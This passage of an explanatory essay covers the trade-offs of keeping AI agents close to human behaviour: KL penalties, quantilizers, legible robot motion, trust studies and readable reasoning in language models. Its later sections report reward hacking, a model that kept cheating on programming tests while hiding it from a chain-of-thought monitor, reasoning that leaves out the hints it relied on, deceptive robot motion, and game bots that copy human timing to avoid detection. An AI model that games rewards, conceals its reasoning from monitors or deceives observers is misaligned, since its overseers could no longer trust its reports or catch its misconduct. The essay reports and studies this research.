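With a divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, a correlation of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.38, but a correlation of 0.4 does not guarantee any gain.

They measure the divergence in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, so it can detect small departures that add up over many steps, as with the accelerating driver. They tested it on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and a language model. In the traffic test, the base policy came from a common model of human driving. Penalising differences in visited states led to better true reward in all four settings, while penalising differences in actions was hard to tune in some. The guarantee still depends on a correlation that designers must estimate without seeing the true reward.

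Other results suggest that closeness matters mainly because it compensates for errors in the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a KL penalty was unnecessary with a reward model trained to be pessimistic, whereas removing the penalty with an ordinary reward model led to reward hacking. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) examines periodically replacing the anchor, the policy from which the penalty measures distance, with the current policy. In theory, doing this over $k$ rounds is equivalent to dividing the penalty's strength by $k$. But the true reward was significantly higher than with one fixed anchor, so distance from the original policy cannot fully explain the result.

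### When a near-copy is worse than a different plan

All these methods assume that the agent can do what people do. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

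Suppose a person succeeds quickly at a task 95% of the time and fails the other 5%, while an agent can only succeed slowly or fail. The user wants the agent to succeed slowly, but it imitates the person most closely by failing every time. Always failing has an agent-first KL divergence of ln 20, or about 3.0, while succeeding slowly has an infinite divergence because the person never does it. A judge looking for differences from the person would also find the failures more convincing.

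Copying only part of what people do can also be dangerous. Suppose people overtake safely by pulling out, accelerating hard and pulling back in. A car with a weaker engine could pull out as they do but fail to get back in before oncoming traffic arrives. Staying behind the slower car would be safer, even if no demonstrator did so.

Christiano finds imitation appealing because an agent that only did what its user would do could not carry out an elaborate scheme unless the user would. But an imperfect imitator does not provide that guarantee. He suggests returning to maximisation, either by inferring what the person is trying to achieve or by having someone rate how well the agent reproduces the intended behaviour. Both options reintroduce a reward that may contain errors. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he looks for a method that works for systems stronger than people in some ways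 and weaker in others.

### The price of outperforming people

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that keeping an agent close to a weak reference policy limits how well it can perform, but allowing it to deviate further lets it exploit errors in the reward.

For a quantilizer, the trade-off is easy to calculate. Suppose the rewards of human actions follow a bell curve. The table gives the quantilizer's average reward in standard deviations above the human average.

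| $q$ | Average reward above people | Limit on expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 × human level |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 2 × |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 × |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 × |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1,000 × |

Each tenfold increase in the harm limit brings a smaller improvement than the last. If people do serious harm once in a billion attempts, a designer might accept $q = 0.001$. If they do it once in a thousand, the same setting gives no guarantee. The agent may do less harm than the limit allows, but the designer can't count on that without knowing more about which high-scoring actions are harmful.

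Cohen and colleagues accept a similar loss of performance for their pessimistic imitator, which they expect to perform somewhat above the human level but below the best possible. The loss is greatest for long tasks that people almost never complete. Suppose a task requires 100 good choices in a row, and people make each one correctly half the time. They would succeed about once in 10³⁰ attempts. A quantilizer that ranked complete plans would need a $q$ of roughly 10⁻³⁰ to succeed reliably, and its bound would then allow harm up to 10³⁰ times the human level.

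## Unnatural behaviour, interpretability and trust

Guo and colleagues warn that the unnatural behaviour of many reinforcement-learning agents raises concerns about interpretability and trust. Kenan, Bremner and Giuliani (2026), in *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations*, similarly call human-like motion a key factor in building trust. Neither paper tests this directly. Guo and colleagues measured how often their robot hand succeeded and how closely its behaviour resembled people's, but they did not ask anyone to predict its movements or decide whether to rely on it.

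The concern combines four claims:

1. People find it harder to predict how an unnatural agent will move.
2. They find it harder to tell what the agent is trying to do.
3. They trust it less.
4. They are right to trust it less.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, people trust lifts without knowing which floor the lift will visit next.

### Predictable and legible motion

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two properties of robot motion that are easy to confuse. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is *legible* if an observer who does not know the goal can infer the goal quickly and confidently.

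Suppose a robot's hand is about to reach for one of two cups. Both cups are 60 centimetres ahead of it, one 20 centimetres to the left and the other 20 centimetres to the right. A straight line to the right-hand cup is the shortest route and the one most people would expect, but at first it looks much like a reach for the left-hand cup. If the hand swings out to the right before moving forward, an observer can identify the cup sooner. But someone who already knew which cup the robot was reaching for would find the detour odd.

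The usual model assumes that observers expect efficient movement. After the hand has moved from its start $S$ to a point $Q$, the observer gives each possible goal $G$ a probability of

$$P(G \mid \text{motion so far}) \;\propto\; P(G)\, e^{\,V_G(S) - V_G(Q)}$$

where $V_G(Q)$ is the cost of the cheapest path from $Q$ to $G$. A goal becomes more probable as the hand gets closer to it. The table applies the formula to the two cups, with both equally likely at first and cost measured as path length in tenths of a metre. The exaggerated path goes to a point 15 centimetres forward and 20 to the right, then straight ahead to the cup.

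| | Straight path | Exaggerated path |
|---|---|---|
| Total length | 63 cm | 70 cm |
| Probability of the correct cup, 15 cm forward | 60% | 82% |
| Probability of the correct cup, 30 cm forward | 75% | 88% |

The most legible motion can therefore be less natural than a plain reach. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, set a limit on how surprising a movement could be. Exaggeration within that limit helped people identify the goal, but exaggeration beyond it confused them and made them less confident.

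### Predicting a movement

*Spatiotemporal Movement Planning and Rapid Adaptation for Manual Interaction* (Huber, Kupferberg and colleagues, 2013) provides some of the best evidence that human-like motion is easier to predict. In its handover experiment, people sat at a table while a robot passed them six wooden cubes. One robot was a humanoid and the other was an industrial arm with no head or torso. Each robot used two kinds of movement, one with the smooth rise and fall in speed of a human reach and one with the abrupt changes in acceleration common in factories. Both movements took 1.2 seconds and had the same start and end points.

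The researchers timed how long people took to start reaching for the cube after it left the table. A shorter delay suggests that the person worked out sooner where the cube was going.

| Who passed the cube | Human-like movement | Factory movement |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | 0.47 s | 0.61 s |
| Industrial arm | 0.71 s | 0.85 s |
| Another person | 0.23 s | – |

Human-like movement saved 0.14 seconds with either robot. Replacing the arm with the humanoid saved 0.24 seconds, so the robot's body mattered more than its style of movement. But different people worked with the two robots, and the groups were small, with usable data from 10 people for the humanoid and 16 or 17 for the arm. The researchers also planned the human-like movement in space and the factory movement in joint angles. This gave the hand a different path, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of speed.

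People also relied on habit. When a human partner passed the cube 20 centimetres to one side of the usual place, the average wait rose from 0.23 to 0.53 seconds. A natural movement to an unexpected place can evidently be about as hard to anticipate as a robot's movement.

People might get used to an odd robot. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, showed people examples of a robot's movements and then tested how well they could predict new ones. *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) explains that the natural movements in this study mimicked people, while the unnatural ones were designed to seem artificial. Seeing examples improved predictions significantly, but how much it helped depended on how natural the motion was. In the handover study, people's reactions got faster over six handovers from a human partner who kept to one place, but not over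 six from a robot.

This supports the first claim for short reaches with an obvious purpose. It is weaker evidence about long tasks, where people vary widely and a machine that always does the same thing may be easier to predict than a person.

### Working out the goal

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested legibility with 18 people and a real two-armed robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup for each tea order, and the person had to work out which cup it was reaching for and gather the matching ingredients. In the third order, the critical one, two cups stood close together and far from the robot.

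Every participant worked with legible, predictable and *functional* robot motions, all equally long. Functional motion only has to reach the cup without hitting anything, and it came from a planner that searches for a path partly at random. Of the three, it is the closest to the behaviour of an agent trained on reward alone, though no reinforcement learning was involved.

People identified the cup in a third less time with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. They took longest with functional motion. Legible motion did not significantly shorten the whole task compared with predictable motion, partly because some people identified the cup early but then looked back to check.

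The comparison probably exaggerates the harm done by unnatural motion. Dragan and colleagues generated several functional paths and used the least legible one, which at times seemed to head for the wrong cup. They chose it to include cases where a functional planner misleads people by accident, so the result describes a bad case rather than a typical one.

People still formed ideas about what the erratic arm was doing. One thought it was searching before it chose a cup, and another said it "tricked me", but the planner had done neither. So an unnatural movement may lead an observer to a confident but wrong explanation, which is arguably worse than no explanation.

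After the task, participants tended to rate the legible motion as the more predictable one, and some described it as natural or direct. The researchers suspected that people were rationalising whatever had been easy to work with, so they asked 16 other people to imagine the robot's reach before watching it. About 70% of this group chose the predictable motion as the better match for what they had imagined. Asking people to rate naturalness may therefore be unreliable, because judges who call a robot hand human-like may partly mean that they could easily see what it was doing.

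Human-like motion can reveal an object's weight as well as a goal. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way*, a review, describes an experiment in which people watched videos of a person or a humanoid robot lifting an object weighing between 100 and 400 grams. The researchers programmed the robot's movements to vary with weight as a person's do. Viewers judged the weight as accurately from the robot as from the person.

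A robot can also show its goal without moving like a person. In *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust in interaction*, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2026) gave an industrial arm a screen that showed simple eyes, an arrow or nothing. People had to predict which of six coloured squares the arm would move to. They took about 3.7 seconds with eyes and 4.4 without a cue in the first study, and 3.6 and 4.1 seconds in a repeat. Times with arrows were in between. In an earlier experiment, *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, such eyes did not make the robot seem more human-like.

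*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that a robot give way or ask for clarification when its motion cannot make its intention clear.

### Saying you trust a robot and relying on it

In the tea experiment, people trusted the robot significantly less when it used functional motion. They trusted legible and predictable motion about equally, and felt equally safe with both. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites other studies in which legible motion did increase perceived safety and trust. Erratic motion is a problem across these findings, but clearer motion does not always help.

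The broadest evidence on human-like features comes from a 2021 meta-analysis by Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch, which covered 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. Human-like features had a medium-sized positive effect overall, but no positive effect on perceived safety, empathy or task performance. The benefits were consistent for social robots but not for other uses. The studies covered features such as faces and voices as well as movement, so the average effect is weak evidence about whether a robot hand should grip a door handle as a person does.

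Kenan and colleagues showed 21 people a simulated arm writing letters with movements learned from human handwriting. The participants rated it 71.5 on a scale from 0 for a printed font to 100 for human writing. When asked how human-like motion affects a robot, they gave mildly favourable answers, averaging 3.52 out of 5 for predictability and 3.24 for trust. However, the participants did not work with the arm, and the study had no comparison group that watched a less human-like one.

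People's opinions of a robot can also differ from how they act towards it. For *In Sync*, Bartkowski (2023) built a flexible robot with no human features that bent as the person in front of it moved. In an experiment with 51 people, those whose movements the robot matched gave it significantly higher trust ratings, but they were no more willing to risk money in a trust game.

The robot eyes improved prediction but did not increase trust. In the first study, average trust on a five-point scale was 3.21 with eyes, 3.77 with arrows and 3.76 with no cue. The order was similar in the second study, but the overall difference between groups was not significant. Much of the gap came from two trials in which the eyes or arrow pointed to the wrong square. In the first study, trust then fell from 3.75 to 2.36 with eyes and from 4.14 to 3.18 with arrows. People with no cue never saw a misleading one,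 so the comparison does not show that eyes themselves reduce trust. The drop after misleading cues seems reasonable, and much of the lost trust returned after 12 trials without an error.

None of these experiments compared a reward-trained agent with a more human-like version of it. Someone could make that comparison with the agents Guo and colleagues trained, by letting people watch several attempts and then bet on whether the next one would succeed.

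### Whether the distrust is justified

Distrust of unnatural agents is justified if they are less reliable. In the robot-hand tasks, how natural an agent looked was a poor guide to its reliability. The RLPD agent succeeded far more often than the behavioural clone, yet the two fooled judges about equally often. On the hammer task, a person who chose the most natural-looking of Guo and colleagues' agents could easily have picked one that always failed.

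In driving, by contrast, agents kept close to human behaviour caused fewer at-fault collisions in recorded traffic. The difference is probably that other drivers have to anticipate what a car will do, whereas hammering a nail doesn't depend on anyone anticipating the hammer's movements.

Human-likeness is also weaker evidence of reliability once developers aim for it. Suppose that half of all robots are reliable, and that 80% of the reliable ones and 20% of the others happen to move naturally. A robot that moves naturally then has an 80% chance of being reliable. If developers train every robot to move naturally, that chance falls to 50%. The robots are as reliable as before, but people who learned to trust natural movement will trust too many of them.

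*Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that explanations and human-like appearance do not consistently bring people's trust into line with a robot's actual reliability. It also distinguishes physical safety from the feeling of safety. For example, one control method adjusted a robot arm's safety margin according to how uncertain its forecast of the person's hand movement was. This cut intrusions into the safety zone about tenfold, but the researchers did not measure whether people felt safer.

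A defender of human-likeness could reply that success rates are measured in familiar tests. When conditions change, people have a better idea of how another person will fail than of how an unfamiliar agent will. This is a good reason for caution about an agent that opens doors with the back of its hand, but it supports human-likeness only if an agent that moves like a person also fails like one.

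### A familiar surface and an unfamiliar process

An agent built with Guo and colleagues' method moves in segments learned from people, but it chooses among them by expected reward, not as a person would. If the hand pauses before it grips the handle, the pause may come from a recorded segment. In that case, an observer who concludes that the agent is checking its aim is giving the demonstrator's reason for pausing rather than the agent's.

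The robot that lifted objects of different weights is an even clearer case, because researchers had programmed its movements to look effortful. They could just as easily have made it lift a light object as if it were heavy, and viewers would presumably have misjudged the weight.

This hidden difference mattered in Go. By 2022, the program KataGo was far stronger than any person, and its style was familiar to players who studied with such programs. Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to find its weaknesses. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, mostly by encircling a ring-shaped group of stones without KataGo detecting the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo. Human players can see such a threat, so KataGo's ordinary play gave them little reason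 to suspect that the program would miss it.

A better way to anticipate such failures is to study the mechanism or to search for them deliberately, as Wang and colleagues did. Human-like behaviour can make an agent easier to work with, but it does not explain how the agent reaches its decisions.

### Reward and readable reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers train them by reinforcement learning to answer correctly. A reward that depends only on the answer does not favour readable reasoning, just as the door reward does not favour a robot hand that grips the handle.

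In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported this problem with R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without example solutions. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek first trained the next model, R1, on readable examples, then added a reward for staying in one language. This reward slightly lowered performance, much as penalties for shaking lowered some agents' scores in games.

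Later in 2025, Arun Jose examined 14 reasoning models and found that most of them, apart from Anthropic's Claude models, sometimes wrote illegible reasoning followed by a clear answer. Their reasoning was less legible on harder questions. When a model had to answer from only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the models were using the illegible text. But over repeated attempts at the same questions, less legible reasoning was no more likely to lead to a correct answer, so it may not have given the models any advantage.

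More reassuringly, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in December 2025 that reinforcement learning at the scale then used for leading models did not materially reduce a monitor's ability to detect misbehaviour from written reasoning. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Reward training can make reasoning harder to read, depending on the model and on what else the developers reward, but a monitor can catch a stated plan to cheat even if the surrounding text is clumsy.

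Readable reasoning can also be misleading. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions with a hint to the answer. In cases where the hint had evidently changed the response, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39% of the time.

Rewarding reasoning for looking acceptable can make this worse. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever a monitor found that its reasoning included a plan to cheat on programming tests. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer mentioned it in its reasoning. A reward for staying in one language carries less risk of this, because it does not depend on whether the reasoning reveals cheating.

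### Deception and cheating

A robot whose motion people read easily is also well placed to mislead them. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the mathematics of legible motion to deception, where a robot moves so that observers infer the wrong goal. In the two-cup example, a hand reaching for the right-hand cup could first swing out to the left, and an observer would give the wrong cup a probability of 82%.

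Guo and colleagues name deception and manipulation as possible misuses of human-like agents, and give cheating in competitive games as an example. They also suggest that their method could be useful in strategy games, where agents act unnaturally fast, because segments of human play would set a realistic rhythm without hand-written delays. That rhythm would also help players cheat with a program that could choose better moves than they do. An organiser who looks for inhumanly fast or regular actions would catch an ordinary program, but not one whose timing comes from recordings of people.

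Researchers can also use measures of human-likeness to detect agents. A classifier that separates agents from people is useful to an organiser while cheats cannot train against it. Once they can, the classifier gives them the same kind of training signal that adversarial imitation uses.

Many uses of human-like agents involve no deception. A player who chooses a computer opponent knows what it is, and the people in the Diplomacy tournament knew an agent was playing. Disclosure keeps people from mistaking an agent for a person, but it may not stop them from relying too much on the agent's manner. Participants in the tea experiment knew they were working with a robot and still attributed intentions to it.

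### The value of an alien move

Training an agent to resemble people also risks losing good ideas that no person has had. The best-known example is a move by DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, against the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, further in than was conventional. Its network estimated the chance of a person playing there at about one in 10,000. Some commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game, and players came to admire the move.

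An agent strongly anchored to human play would have chosen that move only if it greatly improved the chance of winning. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1 and a reward of 1 for winning, a move that people choose once in 10,000 times becomes as likely as one they choose half the time only if it raises the chance of winning by 85 percentage points. At a strength of 0.001, an improvement of less than one point is enough. AlphaGo used a network trained on human games to guide its search, but the search could still choose moves that the network rated as unlikely. An agent that starts from human habits can therefore make surprising moves if the pull towards those habits is weak.

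People have since learned from such programs. In a 2023 paper, Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. Judged by a superhuman program, the players' decisions improved markedly after such programs appeared. Players also broke with earlier patterns more often, and their new moves tended to be good. In chess, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar ideas from the internal workings of the program AlphaZero and showed positions illustrating them to four grandmasters, who then got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in similar positions.

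However, strange moves can also be bad ones. In the fourth game, Lee played an unexpected move, and AlphaGo followed it with several odd-looking mistakes and lost. Spectators who had learned from move 37 to trust the program's strange choices would have been wrong to do so here.

Go is also an unusually safe setting for learning from a program that plays unlike people. A professional can spend weeks on one position, using the program to explore what would follow from each alternative, and risks only losing a game. Someone who takes a cube from a robot arm has about a second to work out where the hand is going, and a pedestrian in front of a car may have little longer. The case for movement that people can already read is stronger in those settings, even if unfamiliar movement would be slightly more efficient.
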